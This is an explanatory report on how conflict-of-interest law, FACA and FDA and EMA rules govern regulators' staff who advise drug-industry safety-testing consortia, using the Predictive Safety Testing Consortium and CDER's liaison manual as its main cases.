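Congress has set different rules for organizations that write technical standards, which cover matters such as the strength of a material or the method for testing a product. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 required agencies generally to use these organizations' standards, and to help develop them when doing so served the public interest and the agency's mission.

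In its 1998 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel inferred from this act that federal employees could serve without a waiver on a standards organization's board if the board played an integral part in setting standards, but not if its duties were purely administrative. The office also agreed that an official could chair a working committee without triggering section 208, as long as the position carried no fiduciary duty and did not make the official an employee of the organization. The test was the official's legal position in the organization, and voting on a technical question did not make a committee member a director.

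The White House Office of Management and Budget gives agencies more detailed instructions in *OMB Circular A-119*. The 1998 version allowed federal representatives to vote on standards and chair meetings but required them to "refrain from involvement in the internal management" of the standards organization. They could not help choose its salaried officers, set staff pay or write its administrative policies. The circular also instructed them not to dominate the organization.

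Some commenters wanted a stricter rule that would let officials advise but not vote or chair committees. The budget office refused because it believed Congress wanted federal representatives to participate fully and equally. Another commenter feared that an agency might use a private standard to regulate "through the back door." For example, if builders everywhere adopted a construction standard, an agency that had helped write it could influence an industry it had no authority to regulate. The budget office responded by limiting agencies to work that clearly furthered their missions.

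The circular no longer separates writing standards from managing the standards organization. The Office of Management and Budget's notice introducing the current version, *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), encouraged agencies to take part in "standards body governance" as well as voting. Each agency decides the extent of its staff's participation. The circular itself, *Circular No. A-119, Revised*, still tells representatives to avoid undue influence or the appearance of it, and federal ethics laws still apply. Agencies still work under the circular, and the Department of Energy's page *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (April 30, 2026) provides templates for the annual reports.

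Officials have this freedom in organizations that follow a fairly open process. The circular defines a voluntary consensus standards body as one that is open to interested parties, lets no single interest dominate its decisions and has an appeals process. These requirements resemble FACA's rules on balance and openness, but the budget office said in 1998 that FACA would not ordinarily apply because the members were writing standards, not advising the government. A drug safety consortium that admitted only companies and kept its discussions private would probably not qualify. In that case, officials on its board could not rely on the 1998 opinion, but they could use the general exemption for nonprofits, available since 2013.

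### One scientist, three possible roles

Suppose the nonprofit that runs the liver test consortium invites a federal toxicologist to take part, and the toxicologist's agency has authority to assign staff to outside organizations and no stricter rules of its own. How section 208 applies depends on the toxicologist's role.

| Role | What the toxicologist does | From the 1996 opinion to April 2013 | Since April 2013 |
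|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Votes on the nonprofit's budget, staff and membership fees | Forbidden without a statute, a waiver or an effective release from fiduciary duty | Allowed if the agency assigns the toxicologist to the board |
| Voting committee member | Votes on which blood markers to study | Allowed if the position carries no fiduciary duty and is not employment | Unchanged |
| Liaison | Explains what evidence the agency would want, without voting | Allowed | Unchanged |

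The committees discussed in the 1998 opinion were all in standards organizations, but its reasoning is based on the positions listed in section 208, so it should apply to this nonprofit too.

To decide whether someone is a director, agency ethics officials must look at the position's actual powers and duties, not just its title. The ethics office explained this during the 2013 rulemaking, after one agency pointed out that some nonprofits call their leaders "council members" and asked for the exemption to cover equivalent positions. The office kept the statute's wording. Members of the toxicologist's committee might legally be directors if the committee could spend the nonprofit's money or hire its staff, while a "director" whose position was purely honorary might not be.

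If the toxicologist owned a large block of shares in one of the five drug companies, the exemption would not cover that personal interest, and Section 208 would still apply, even to a liaison.

Since 2013, agencies that keep their employees off nonprofit boards have usually done so by choice. The FDA, for example, bars its staff from fiduciary roles in consortia.

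## The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium: the FDA as adviser, not member

On March 16, 2006, the FDA announced that several large drug companies would begin testing one another's laboratory methods for spotting harmful drugs through the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium. The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit in Tucson, Arizona, would run the consortium. The FDA would advise it without joining and would later judge its results. The agency's drug center now lists about 60 consortia in which its staff take part (*FDA's Scientific Public Private Partnerships and Consortia*), so this early case is useful for examining whether a regulator can advise a consortium and stay independent. The FDA's own ties to C-Path, which it had helped to found and went on to fund, make the case harder to interpret.

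### What the companies agreed to do

Drug companies had developed their own tests for early signs of damage to the kidneys, liver and other organs. The FDA explained in its announcement, published in Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006), that these tests were of limited value to it because nobody independent had validated them. Companies also used different methods, so the agency's scientists were unsure which to prefer.

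Under the plan, a company would share the details of its method, and another member would test whether the results were reproducible. C-Path would collect and summarize the findings and submit them to the FDA. Methods the agency found reliable would then form the basis for FDA guidelines on which safety tests to use. The FDA, "while not a member of the Partnership," would advise.

In its announcement, the FDA counted five companies in one sentence and listed eight in another, along with SRI International, a nonprofit research organization that had helped to found C-Path. The consortium grew quickly, and by the time of its first results, C-Path reported that it included the sixteen largest drug companies. It has since shrunk to five members, two of which, Roche and Genentech, belong to the same corporate group. C-Path's page *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* lists the FDA and the European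 and Japanese regulators separately from the members.

Much of the early legal work concerned competition. Companies that share research and settle on common methods risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. Jill Wechsler, Washington correspondent of the trade magazine *Pharmaceutical Executive*, reported in 2006 that "dozens of lawyers" had to define an area in which the companies could cooperate safely. Patents were another difficulty. According to the Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners*, a company could patent a testing method developed in the collaboration but had to give the other members access to it.

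The FDA's involvement probably mattered a good deal to the companies. Woosley, Myers and Goodsaid (2010), in *The Critical Path Institute's Approach to Precompetitive Sharing and Advancing Regulatory Science*, wrote that the drug industry had shown no willingness to share data or knowledge until the agency launched its Critical Path Initiative in 2004. Raymond Woosley was C-Path's president and Federico Goodsaid had reviewed the consortium's work for the FDA, so they were not neutral. But their account is plausible, since a company has little reason to show rivals its methods unless it expects the agency to accept the result.

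### From a company's laboratory to an FDA decision

The consortium's first success was with kidney tests. Toxicologists usually look for kidney damage by measuring two waste products in the blood, creatinine and urea nitrogen. Both tests are about a century old and miss subtle injuries. Woosley (2010), in *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements*, a set of slides for a talk, charted the route by which a better test could reach the FDA:

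1. The companies sign a legal agreement and form a coordinating committee. They set out the planned work in a written document.
2. Working groups of company scientists share their methods and results. The kidney group had 23 new biological markers to consider.
3. C-Path submits the best evidence to the regulators. On June 15, 2007, it sent the FDA and the European Medicines Agency data on seven kidney markers.
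4. A review team at each agency examines the submission. On April 7, 2008, the two agencies announced that they had qualified the seven markers.

Qualification means a regulator accepts a test for a stated purpose, in this case detecting kidney injury in laboratory studies of rats. Any company can then rely on the test for that purpose. In 2018 the FDA qualified a combined measure of six urine markers for early trials in healthy volunteers. It told drug developers they could use the measure in their applications without resubmitting the evidence or having the agency review it again. A single biased or mistaken qualification could therefore affect the reviews of many drugs.

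The FDA may advise the consortium before regulatory review begins. Woosley's chart shows regulators giving advice twice before then, apparently once during planning and once during the research. In the liver test example, an FDA scientist could tell the five companies that the agency would want data from patients with muscle disease, but could not promise that the agency would accept their test, because that decision has to wait for the review. The chart shows the order of these stages, but it is only an inference that advisers must stay out of the matter once C-Path has submitted the data.

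The FDA seems to have kept its advisers and reviewers apart. None of the eleven FDA staff who reviewed the kidney submission had been in the working group that compiled it, although at least two other FDA scientists had. The European agency was less strict, since at least one of its reviewers had also been in the working group.

Even so, the reviewers may have found it hard to ignore their colleagues' earlier involvement. Woosley said this kind of research aims for a scientific consensus between the companies that will use a method and the FDA, which will accept it. If the advisers have done their job, much of the persuading is over before the review begins. That saves time and spares companies useless studies, but it also makes it more awkward for the FDA to refuse the method.

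Instead of qualifying a marker, the FDA can issue a letter of support encouraging further study. It issued one for four markers of pancreatic damage, although nobody had yet established what levels in human samples should cause concern. Such a letter is weaker than a qualification, but it is still a public endorsement of a consortium's unfinished work by the agency that will later judge it.

The FDA took more than two years to accept a plan for a new panel of kidney markers, which the consortium and a partner organization submitted in September 2022. In its *Qualification Plan Determination Letter* (2024), the agency asked them to address a list of scientific issues and recommendations before making their final submission. This is reasonable evidence that the agency does not simply approve what the consortium sends, but it does not show whether the FDA would have been stricter with applicants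 it had not advised.

The consortium has also produced a liver test much like the one in the example. The standard blood tests for liver damage measure enzymes also found in muscle, so they can mislead doctors when a patient has muscular dystrophy. The FDA's drug center has qualified an additional test, which measures glutamate dehydrogenase, an enzyme found mainly in the liver.

### How the design fits the legal limits

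The companies' agreement does not appear to be public, so the legal reasons for the consortium's design are mostly a matter of inference.

| Feature | Evidence for it | Limit it helps the FDA respect |
|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit runs the consortium | The 2006 announcement | FACA, which would apply if the FDA managed or controlled a group that advised it |
| The FDA does not join or vote | The announcement rules out membership. The lack of a vote is an inference from this. | FACA, and the conflict-of-interest law that generally kept officials off outside boards until 2013 |
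| C-Path submits the evidence | The announcement and Woosley's slides | The principle that an agency should not judge its own work |
| FDA staff review the evidence in a separate stage | Woosley's slides and the membership of the review team | The need to avoid deciding before the evidence is complete |

In 2006, the FDA and C-Path gave scientific and practical reasons for this design: independent validation of the companies' tests, and "neutral ground" where the agency and industry could work together. They did not mention FACA or section 208 in the announcement. The best evidence of a concern about independence came later. *The Role of Public–Private Partnerships in Catalyzing the Critical Path* (Maxfield, Buckman‐Garner and Parekh, 2017) explains that the FDA's drug center had adopted a formal process for its staff's work with consortia, partly to avoid conflicts of interest and the appearance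 of undue influence. This supports the inferences in the table but does not prove what the organizers had in mind in 2006.

C-Path's role in writing the submission may also help the FDA under FACA, since a private contractor's authorship of the final report counted in the agency's favor in the case of the 1989 food safety panel. A more basic argument is that C-Path is asking the agency for a decision, much as a company does when it applies for drug approval, rather than advising it. The difference between asking and advising is fairly small here, because the companies were helping to determine which tests the FDA should recommend to the whole industry.

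The design does less to limit industry's influence over the research itself. The companies supply the methods and much of the data, and scientists from Merck and from Genentech and Roche serve as the consortium's industry co-directors. The American Association of Kidney Patients is an associate member, so companies are not the only participants. But FACA's requirement of balanced membership does not apply, and C-Path can decide how large a role outsiders have.

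### The FDA as a founder and funder of C-Path

The FDA announcement that called the agency a nonmember of the consortium also listed it as one of C-Path's three "founding partners," with the University of Arizona and SRI International. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Planning “Institute For Global Pharmaceutical Development” Consortium* had already reported that the three were forming a research center modeled on one for food processing and packaging. In a later presentation, C-Path (2024) gave the FDA a less direct role, describing C-Path as an independent nonprofit formed "in response to" the agency's initiative. But the two organizations' 2015 agreement, FDA's *MOU 225-15-017*, describes C-Path as "created in 2005 by the University of Arizona and the FDA."

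Founding C-Path did not obviously give the FDA control of it. By March 2006 the institute had received more than $11 million from the state of Arizona, local governments, foundations and other donors. The FDA and C-Path signed their first agreement, FDA's *MOU 225-05-8000*, in the autumn of 2005. It gave the agency no power over C-Path's board, staff or budget. Each side would pay its own way to meetings, and either could leave with 30 days' notice. As its rules required, the FDA published the agreement in the Federal Register, as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States Food and Drug Administration* (2005). The terms the companies agreed to are apparently not public.

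The FDA later became a major funder of C-Path. HigherGov's *U18FD005320*, an entry in a database of federal grants, shows that an FDA award to C-Path grew from $2.1 million in 2014 to $97.8 million when it ended in 2024. Most of this seems to have come from the FDA's own budget, with smaller amounts from other federal health funds. The agency also funded a project on testing drugs with miniature organs and similar laboratory models, which C-Path launched in 2023 within the safety consortium's program.

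Through these payments, the regulator funds an organization that brings it evidence to judge, whereas the usual worry is about money going from industry to the regulator. This has some advantages, since public money makes C-Path less dependent on company fees and probably more attentive to what the FDA needs. But an agency that has founded, funded and praised a project also has a reason to want it to succeed.

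The FDA's leaders praised the consortium before it had produced anything. At its launch, Deputy Commissioner Janet Woodcock, who had signed the 2005 agreement, called the consortium "unprecedented" and a "shining example" of the work the agency wanted to see. She later became director of the drug center, which decides whether to qualify the consortium's tests. Section 208 does not cover an agency's wish to see its own initiative succeed, because that is not a financial interest.

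The FACA question is also harder because the FDA helped create C-Path and C-Path takes federal money. Neither was true of the bar association's committee on judges, which the Supreme Court held in 1989 was not covered by the act. If a court treated C-Path as a "quasi-public" body like the National Academy of Sciences, its consortium might count as an advisory committee even though the FDA did not run it.

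A court would probably not go that far. Congress chartered the Academy and gave it the task of advising the government, whereas C-Path is an ordinary tax-exempt corporation that mostly coordinates other people's research. There is also no public sign that the FDA manages or controls the consortium. But much depends on what happens in the meetings, which outsiders have no right to attend.

The evidence most awkward for the FDA is the 2015 agreement, which says that the agency and C-Path "will jointly create and participate in" consortia and other activities. If the FDA jointly created a consortium to obtain advice from it, a court could find that the agency had "established" it and that FACA applied no matter who ran the meetings. This argument is weaker for the safety consortium, because the 2006 announcement describes that consortium as an arrangement between C-Path and the companies.

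BioCentury's *Beyond advisory committees* names C-Path among several organizations that have played a valuable role in giving the FDA outside expertise. If the agency gets more of its advice through such organizations, the public will have fewer chances to hear it.

### The 2007 law and the promise about funders

Congress gave these arrangements an explicit legal basis in September 2007. Under 21 U.S.C. § 360bbb-5, *Critical Path Public-Private Partnerships*, the FDA may enter collaborative agreements with outside organizations to carry out the Critical Path Initiative. The partner must be a college or university, a group of them, or a tax-exempt nonprofit under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. A drug company is therefore ineligible, although it can take part in a project run by an eligible organization.

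The partner must have experienced staff and biomedical expertise. It must also satisfy the FDA that it can:

- develop and critically evaluate tools for making medical products and for identifying their benefits and risks
- build partnerships with a wide range of groups, including patients, doctors, insurers, government agencies and manufacturers
- raise money from governments, foundations and private individuals

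The list of funders does not include companies. By law, the partner must promise not to accept money for a project from any organization that makes or distributes products regulated by the FDA. However, it may take industry money if it promises in its agreement with the FDA that the results "will not be influenced by any source of funding." C-Path needs this exception because its member companies pay fees that support the research.

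The FDA must also report to Congress every year on what the partnerships have done. The law does not exempt them from FACA, although Congress did exempt the partnership against health care fraud.

C-Path's promise is one sentence in the 2015 agreement. The agreement provides no way to check whether C-Path has kept it, and another clause states that the agreement creates no "binding, enforceable obligations against any Party." If C-Path broke the promise, the FDA could end the agreement with 30 days' notice or refuse to qualify the test in question, but it probably could not sue C-Path for breach.

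The promise is also limited to the results. Companies can influence a project earlier by choosing which tests to study and which data to share. Suppose all five companies in the liver example own the equipment for one test and none has the equipment for a better one. They could study the test they already use, report every number honestly and still end up with a standard that suits them.

Several checks would make the promise more credible, and the simplest is to compare the final analysis with a plan written before the studies began. The FDA's current process allows this because a consortium must submit a qualification plan before its final evidence. A reviewer can then see whether the group changed its measures after looking at the data.

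The FDA could also ask about work the consortium did not submit. At the last stage of the current process, the consortium must supply all the data and analyses needed for a decision on the markers it has put forward, but that may leave out the markers it dropped. Of the 23 kidney markers in Woosley's account, 16 were not in the first submission. There may have been good scientific reasons for leaving them out, but a reviewer looking for a funder's influence would want to know them.

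Independent repetition is another possible check, and the consortium already does some by having companies test one another's methods. A company has good reason to point out flaws in a rival's test. But all members benefit when the FDA accepts more tests, so they are less independent than a laboratory with no stake in the outcome.

Disclosing funders is the easiest check but also the weakest, because it tells readers where to look for bias but not whether there was any. Bioanalysis Zone's *FDA endorses urine biomarker panel for monitoring drug-related kidney injury risks* lists the financial backers of the project behind the kidney plan that the FDA accepted in 2024, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson, Merck and Pfizer. In *Immunoaffinity proteomics for kidney injury biomarkers in male beagle dogs*, Naboulsi, Planatscher and colleagues (2024) acknowledged both the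 consortium members' money and the FDA and European scientists "who served as advisors."

The 2007 law requires none of these checks. The FDA does review the evidence itself, which probably protects the public better than the promise does.

### The European Medicines Agency's wider choice of roles

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, advised the safety consortium alongside the FDA. In other research projects, it can do more than advise. *Involvement of the European Medicines Agency in multi-stakeholder regulatory science research projects* (Saesen, Machado and colleagues, 2023) describes three possible roles for the agency.

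As an adviser, the EMA sits on a project's advisory board or steering committee but does not join the consortium and cannot influence the initial research plan. As a partner, it joins the consortium, helps shape that plan and shares responsibility for producing the results. In exceptional cases it can be the coordinator, setting up and managing the whole project. By this standard, the FDA's role in the safety consortium was a fairly strong form of advising, since its scientists could apparently comment while the companies were still planning their work.

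The EMA has its own safeguards. It stays out of projects with company partners if any of the work is meant to develop a commercial product. To avoid favoring one applicant, it does not commit to a consortium until the competition for the project's grant is over. Its experts refuse to sign nondisclosure agreements with consortia, to avoid conflicts of interest. They are already bound by the confidentiality rules for EU staff, and the agency thinks they should be able to advise without seeing commercial secrets.

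Saesen and colleagues studied whether the people involved thought the EMA's participation was worthwhile. They chose 21 projects that were still running or had recently ended. The agency was an adviser in 15 of them and a partner in six, and coordinated none. Between June and August 2021, a researcher from outside the agency interviewed 23 project coordinators and 17 EMA staff.

All the coordinators answered that the EMA had made their work more scientifically relevant, and nearly all its staff thought they had gained more than they put in. One coordinator explained why they wanted the regulator involved early: "It's better to have them on board while we create the solutions." Otherwise, they would have to finish the work before finding out whether the agency would accept it. Early involvement is sensible for the project, but it should also make a regulator worry about its independence.

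The interviews also brought out several difficulties:

- Some coordinators struggled to get feedback or a prompt reply from their contact at the agency.
- Many EMA experts spent more time on the projects than they had expected, and consortia often wanted more than the agency had agreed to give.
- Experts in advisory roles did not always know how a project was going, because some heard from the consortium only once or twice a year.
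- Requests for help often reached the agency through personal contacts. One coordinator said that approval took several months, if not more than a year, and that the project would not have known how to proceed without a particular scientist at the EMA.
- Only three projects had used, or definitely planned to use, the agency's formal procedures for giving advice or qualifying a new method. Many coordinators did not know about them.

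Some coordinators also wrongly thought that having an EMA expert on the project gave them access to the wider network of European regulators. A consortium that wanted the network's view had to use a formal procedure. A company in an American consortium could easily make a similar mistake and treat one FDA scientist's opinion as the agency's.

The study is better evidence about workload and communication than about independence. The EMA initiated and supervised it, so coordinators may have been reluctant to criticize an agency whose approval they might need. Most of the projects were unfinished, and the sample covered fewer than half of those the agency had joined. The researchers did not interview company representatives. They also did not compare the agency's later decisions on projects it had joined and projects it had not, which would be the most direct way to look for favoritism.

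### Was the adviser role necessary?

The EMA's experience shows that a medicines regulator can be a full partner in a consortium and still do its job. One project it joined as a partner, ConcePTION, studies the safety of medicines in pregnancy and had used or planned to use the agency's own procedure for qualifying new methods. The EMA was therefore helping to produce work that it might also have to judge.

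This is less troubling than it sounds because the EMA's own staff work on the project, while a committee of experts from national regulators gives the opinion on whether to qualify a method. An FDA adviser and an FDA reviewer work for the same agency and may have the same boss, so the FDA has more reason to limit its involvement.

In 2006, US law generally kept FDA officials off C-Path's board and gave the agency good reason not to run the consortium. But it did not clearly prohibit the FDA from joining the consortium as an institution, or its scientists from voting on technical questions.

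The FDA's dealings with Duke University suggest that the agency stayed outside the safety consortium partly by choice. Under FDA's *MOU 225-07-8005*, Duke would convene a partnership to modernize clinical trials, and the FDA would be a "founding partner." That title may not have involved a vote or a board seat, but the agency was willing to belong to this partnership after declining to belong to the consortium.

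The FDA probably lost little by advising the consortium instead of joining it. Advisers can lose track of a project or find that nobody follows their advice, as some of the EMA's experts feared. But the drug companies had a strong reason to listen to the FDA's non-voting advisers, because the agency would later judge the companies' tests.

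## The FDA drug center's rules for staff who work with consortia

The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) requires its director's approval before any employee works with a consortium, and it limits what the employee may tell the companies involved. These rules are in the FDA manual *CDER Staff Participation in Public Private Partnerships and Consortia* (2017). *FDA's CDER Lays Out Rules for Public-Private Partnerships* (Brennan, 2016) reported the manual's release on December 9, 2016, and the manual took effect the next month. CDER had been advising the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium for ten years when it published the manual.

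The center recertified the manual in April 2023 and recorded no changes other than updated forms. The FDA's index of the center's manuals listed no later version in February 2026, and the center's website still directed consortia to the manual in November.

### The painkiller meetings

In October 2013, three years before the manual appeared, news outlets reported that drug companies had paid to attend small private meetings with FDA officials. Two professors ran the meetings through a panel called IMMPACT, which worked on how to test painkillers. Companies paid up to $35,000 to take part, according to CBS News' *Reports*. An Ohio attorney had obtained the organizers' emails through a public records request.

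In 2003 one of the professors, Robert Dworkin, emailed the other that companies were getting "a huge amount for very little money," including "impact on FDA thinking." WORLD's *Pills and bills* quotes the email and describes an official from the National Institutes of Health who considered bringing his own food to avoid a dinner paid for by industry. Star Tribune's *Big drug firms paid for access to FDA painkiller meetings, e-mails say* reported that staff at the same agency worried at the time that the meetings looked like a "pay to play process."

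The FDA replied that it knew of no improprieties and that its staff had recently discussed the design of trials, not particular drugs. Two senators were not satisfied. They demanded the organizers' records and suspected that the meetings had influenced the approval of Zohydro, an opioid painkiller, according to *FDA 'Pay-to-Play' Scandal Drags on as Senators Press Agency, Academics for Details* (Gaffney, 2014). The emails are good evidence of what an organizer thought companies were buying, but they do not prove that any FDA decision changed.

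FDA officials did not profit from the meetings, so the criminal laws on financial conflicts and outside salaries did little to address the complaint. The agency also seems to have asked organizers for little information. *In 'Pay-for-Access' Story, Could FDA Be Experiencing its First Scandal of 2013?* (Gaffney, 2013) reports that people who had arranged meetings with FDA staff could recall the agency requesting only the registration form and the cost of attending.

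The manual does not mention IMMPACT, but it deals with several of the same problems.

### Applying for a liaison

Suppose the nonprofit that runs the liver test consortium wants advice from the drug center and already knows a willing scientist there. The scientist cannot appoint themselves as liaison and must first talk to a supervisor. If the director of the scientist's office is interested, the nonprofit submits a formal application.

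On the FDA's application form, the nonprofit lists the consortium's members and says who funds and governs it. It describes the work it wants help with and states how long that will take and whether the meetings are open to the public. It must also name any center employee with whom it has discussed the request. This record is useful because personal contacts can determine which consortia get help, as they did at the European Medicines Agency.

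A coordinator sends the application to the office director and the center director, who consider how relevant the project is, what it could do for public health, how much staff and travel it would require, and whether it would create a real or apparent conflict of interest. The office director chooses the liaison. The center director may consult ethics officials and lawyers, and must approve the arrangement before the center commits any staff time. The liaison then signs a form acknowledging the rules and reviews with a supervisor what information is off limits.

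At the start of each fiscal year, the liaison reports on what the consortium has done. FDA's *CDER Public Private Partnership (PPP) Liaison Annual Update Form* (2023) requires the liaison to state whether continuing to participate could create a conflict of interest and, if so, how to deal with it. The office director then decides whether the work is still valuable and whether the liaison should stay. This check depends heavily on the liaison's own answer, and the director is usually the person who appointed the liaison.

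Liaisons must promptly report any sign that the nonprofit has broken its promises, and the center director may then end the center's participation. Losing the center would be serious for a consortium that needs the FDA to accept its test. But the manual provides no smaller penalty, and a center that has put years into a project may be reluctant to leave over a violation such as a misleading brochure.

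The manual also covers consortia that contractors create for the FDA, so the center cannot avoid its rules by hiring someone else to form one.

### What the convener promises

The nonprofit must sign a list of assurances:

- Membership and registration fees will be directly related to the costs of the activities.
- The nonprofit will not suggest in its promotion that industry money pays for access to the FDA or influence on it.
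- It will not suggest that the FDA endorses the nonprofit, the participants' activities or any product.
- It will comply with the ethics rules that apply to FDA participants, including those on gifts, speaking fees, travel and job offers.
- Its activities and publications will rest on sound scientific evidence.
- It will publish the outcomes and proceedings of working groups, workshops and scientific meetings, and post regular updates.
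- It will let the FDA review and comment on press releases. This promise is on the form but not in the manual's own list.

The rule on fees limits profit more than the size of the fee, so a convener could still justify charging $35,000 for an expensive meeting. The manual does not define which costs count. The IMMPACT professors collected as much as $50,000 each and used the money for research accounts, assistants and expenses. A convener could argue that some of this spending was a cost of the meetings, and the center would have to decide whether to agree. Even a fee that only covers costs may be too high for a patient group.

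The promise about access applies to "written or oral promotion," so it would not have covered Dworkin's remark about influence, which was in a private email to a colleague. It mainly stops the convener from using access to the liaison as a selling point. It does not stop a consortium from admitting only paying members to its meetings with the liaison, in which case payment still buys access.

Rules against endorsement are also hard to enforce when officials have already praised a project. When C-Path (2025) announced that the FDA had accepted its liver test, it included a notice that the contents were not an endorsement by the agency. The notice disclosed that the FDA and its parent department provided 56% of C-Path's funding, or about $23.7 million. But the announcement also repeated Janet Woodcock's praise from the launch of the safety consortium. Repeating an accurate quotation probably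 breaks no promise, although many readers would take it as the regulator's approval.

The promise to publish may be the most valuable one. Published proceedings provide some of the openness that FACA would require, but they come out after the discussion, when it is harder for critics to influence it.

### What a liaison may say

Liaisons may explain regulations, describe gaps in the evidence and give the center's general view of a scientific problem. They may not discuss a particular company's drug or any confidential information, predict what a review will conclude, or comment on a document that the consortium plans to submit to FDA reviewers. The table shows how these limits apply to the liver test.

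| Subject | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Pointing out that nobody has studied the marker in patients with muscle disease | Telling the consortium that its study of 200 patients is large enough for the FDA |
| The later review | Explaining that reviewers usually care about false alarms | Predicting that reviewers will accept the marker |
| The submission | Explaining how the acceptance procedure works | Suggesting changes to a draft |
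| A company's drug | Explaining a published FDA guideline | Advising the company on its own development program |
| Money | Explaining that staff may not raise funds | Recommending how to spend membership fees |

Liaisons may not have a fiduciary role, and center staff must stay out of a consortium's financial and legal decisions. Staff cannot use their government positions to ask for private money, and the consortium's partners may not appear to raise money on the FDA's behalf.

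These rules are stricter than the FDA's early practice, when its scientists could belong to the group that compiled the kidney submission. A liaison today could discuss the same science but not comment on the submission.

General and specific advice are still hard to separate. If the liaison points out that there are no data from patients with muscle disease, the five companies may spend two years collecting them. The liaison has then changed what the companies will submit without giving an opinion on their evidence. This influence is intended, since under the manual liaisons are supposed to teach the consortium which issues reviewers are likely to think important.

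The center also expects liaisons to consult colleagues about its thinking, and some of those colleagues may later review the submission. The submission may therefore address questions that the reviewers raised through the liaison. This should produce better evidence if they raised the right questions, but if everyone overlooked a problem, the reviewers may be slower to notice it than people who took no part in the earlier discussions.

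A consortium can get more specific advice through the FDA's formal procedure for accepting new tests. In one reply about the safety consortium's liver test, the FDA commented on the consortium's description of the marker and its proposed use. The FDA ruled on the research plan in its *Qualification Plan Determination* (2020). The best argument for restricting liaisons is probably that it moves detailed advice out of closed meetings and into letters that outsiders can read.

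### When the consortium submits its test

If an employee who works with a consortium has a significant role in a directly related submission, the manual lets the center require the employee to withdraw from the review, the consortium or both, but it does not make recusal automatic. The questions and answers attached to the manual set a lower threshold, under which having done any of a liaison's ordinary tasks may be reason enough to stay out of the review. The liaison must raise the issue with a supervisor. The office director and the FDA's ethics staff assess it.

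Suppose a toxicologist at the center has advised the liver test consortium for three years. The toxicologist warned the companies that muscle damage could confuse their results, and they ran a study to check. The nonprofit now asks the FDA to accept the marker. The review team needs a liver specialist, and the toxicologist is the center's best.

The center could keep the toxicologist off the review but let them continue the liaison work. The review team would lose its best specialist, and the toxicologist would have to avoid discussing the submission with the companies. Alternatively, the toxicologist could leave the consortium and join the review. The team would gain their expertise, but they would be judging a study done on their own advice. Withdrawing from both roles would best avoid a conflict of interest but waste the most expertise. The center could also decide that no recusal was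 necessary.

Federal conflict-of-interest law would probably not settle the matter, because the toxicologist has no money at stake. But rejecting the marker might mean admitting that three years of advice had been poor. The toxicologist may still be fair, though the companies' competitors would have good reason to doubt it.

Keeping the toxicologist out of the review is the most defensible choice if the center has another competent specialist. Otherwise, the center could let the toxicologist answer the reviewers' factual questions in writing but take no part in the decision. The manual has no rule on what a recused liaison may tell reviewers, so an informal conversation could undo much of the benefit of the recusal.

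Recusal becomes harder to define once the FDA has accepted a test, because many companies' drug applications may then rely on it. If the center treated all these applications as "directly related" to the consortium's work, the toxicologist could review very few drugs that might harm the liver. A narrower reading would let the toxicologist review applications that rely on a marker the toxicologist helped the consortium develop.

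The FDA's handling of the safety consortium's liver test shows some separation between the people who advise and the people who decide. The Office of Translational Sciences runs the liaison program, but two officials from the Office of New Drugs signed the FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), almost two years after the FDA received the final evidence. The FDA accepted the test only for use alongside the standard tests, in trial participants whose standard liver results are high because of muscle injury.

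The consortium's earlier proposal had covered "healthy subjects and patients." The accepted use was narrower, though either the reviewers or the consortium itself may have narrowed it. This is some evidence that years of cooperation did not make acceptance automatic, but one case cannot show how reviewers usually behave.

FDA's *Office of Translational Sciences 2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists the decision among the office's accomplishments and credits the office with facilitating the collaboration with C-Path that led to the test's acceptance. Both offices answer to the center director, who also approves consortium projects.

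### Board seats

The ban on fiduciary roles applies to liaisons, but the same manual describes how an FDA employee may officially serve as an officer or director of an outside organization. The office director and the center director must find that the service is in the agency's interest, and the FDA's lawyers must determine whether the agency has legal authority to make the assignment.

The difference between a liaison's assignment and a director's explains part of the apparent contradiction. Directors do not have to carry out a liaison's list of duties and are expected only to be "mindful" of the manual's principles. But the manual's rule against making financial and legal decisions applies to all "CDER staff," and a director who obeyed it could do little of a director's work. The center probably meant the rule for employees who advise consortia and regarded board service as an exception,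 but it did not put this in writing.

Oddly, the manual sets detailed limits for employees who only advise a consortium but almost none for those who help govern one. The extra approvals for board service help determine who may serve but do little to control what a director does afterward.

Another passage is hard to reconcile with the center's practice. According to the attached questions and answers, an employee may serve as a liaison "if a federal statute expressly authorizes such service with the organization." Congress has authorized Critical Path partnerships in general, but it probably has not passed a law authorizing service with each of the dozens of groups the center advises. The condition resembles the Justice Department's 1996 position on directors and may have come from older advice about boards.

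### Limits on investments and outside jobs

General federal ethics law lets officials own shares in a company if they stay out of matters that affect it. FDA employees face a stricter rule under 5 CFR part 5501, which contains their parent department's additional ethics requirements. With some exceptions, neither they nor their spouses or minor children may own shares in a "significantly regulated organization", whatever the employee's job.

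A company falls into this category if FDA-regulated products made up at least 10% of its sales in the previous fiscal year, according to FDA's *Fact Sheet*. A company with no sales yet can also qualify, for example if its research is likely to lead to a regulated product, so the ban reaches biotechnology start-ups. It may also surprise shareholders in consumer goods companies, because the drug center regulates fluoride toothpaste, antiperspirants and sunscreen as drugs. FDA's *CDER Hiring Fact Sheet for Prospective Employees 2023* (2023) warns job applicants about this.

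For example, suppose a manufacturer with $50 billion in annual sales, $4 billion of it from medical products, joins the liver test consortium. That 8% share is below the limit, so the liaison may own the company's stock. But section 208 could still require the liaison to recuse from matters that affect the company. If medical sales rose to $5 billion and total sales stayed the same, the liaison would normally have to sell the stock.

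Employees may keep diversified mutual funds, and some may keep a pension from a former employer. Employees who do not have to file financial disclosure reports may hold less than $15,000 in a significantly regulated company, subject to conditions. The commissioner can allow other holdings in exceptional circumstances, but inheriting shares or acquiring them through marriage does not count as exceptional.

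The rules on outside work are also stricter. Employees who file disclosure reports generally cannot hold a job with a significantly regulated company, according to a note in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). Serving as a liaison does not require permission for outside work, because it is part of the employee's government job.

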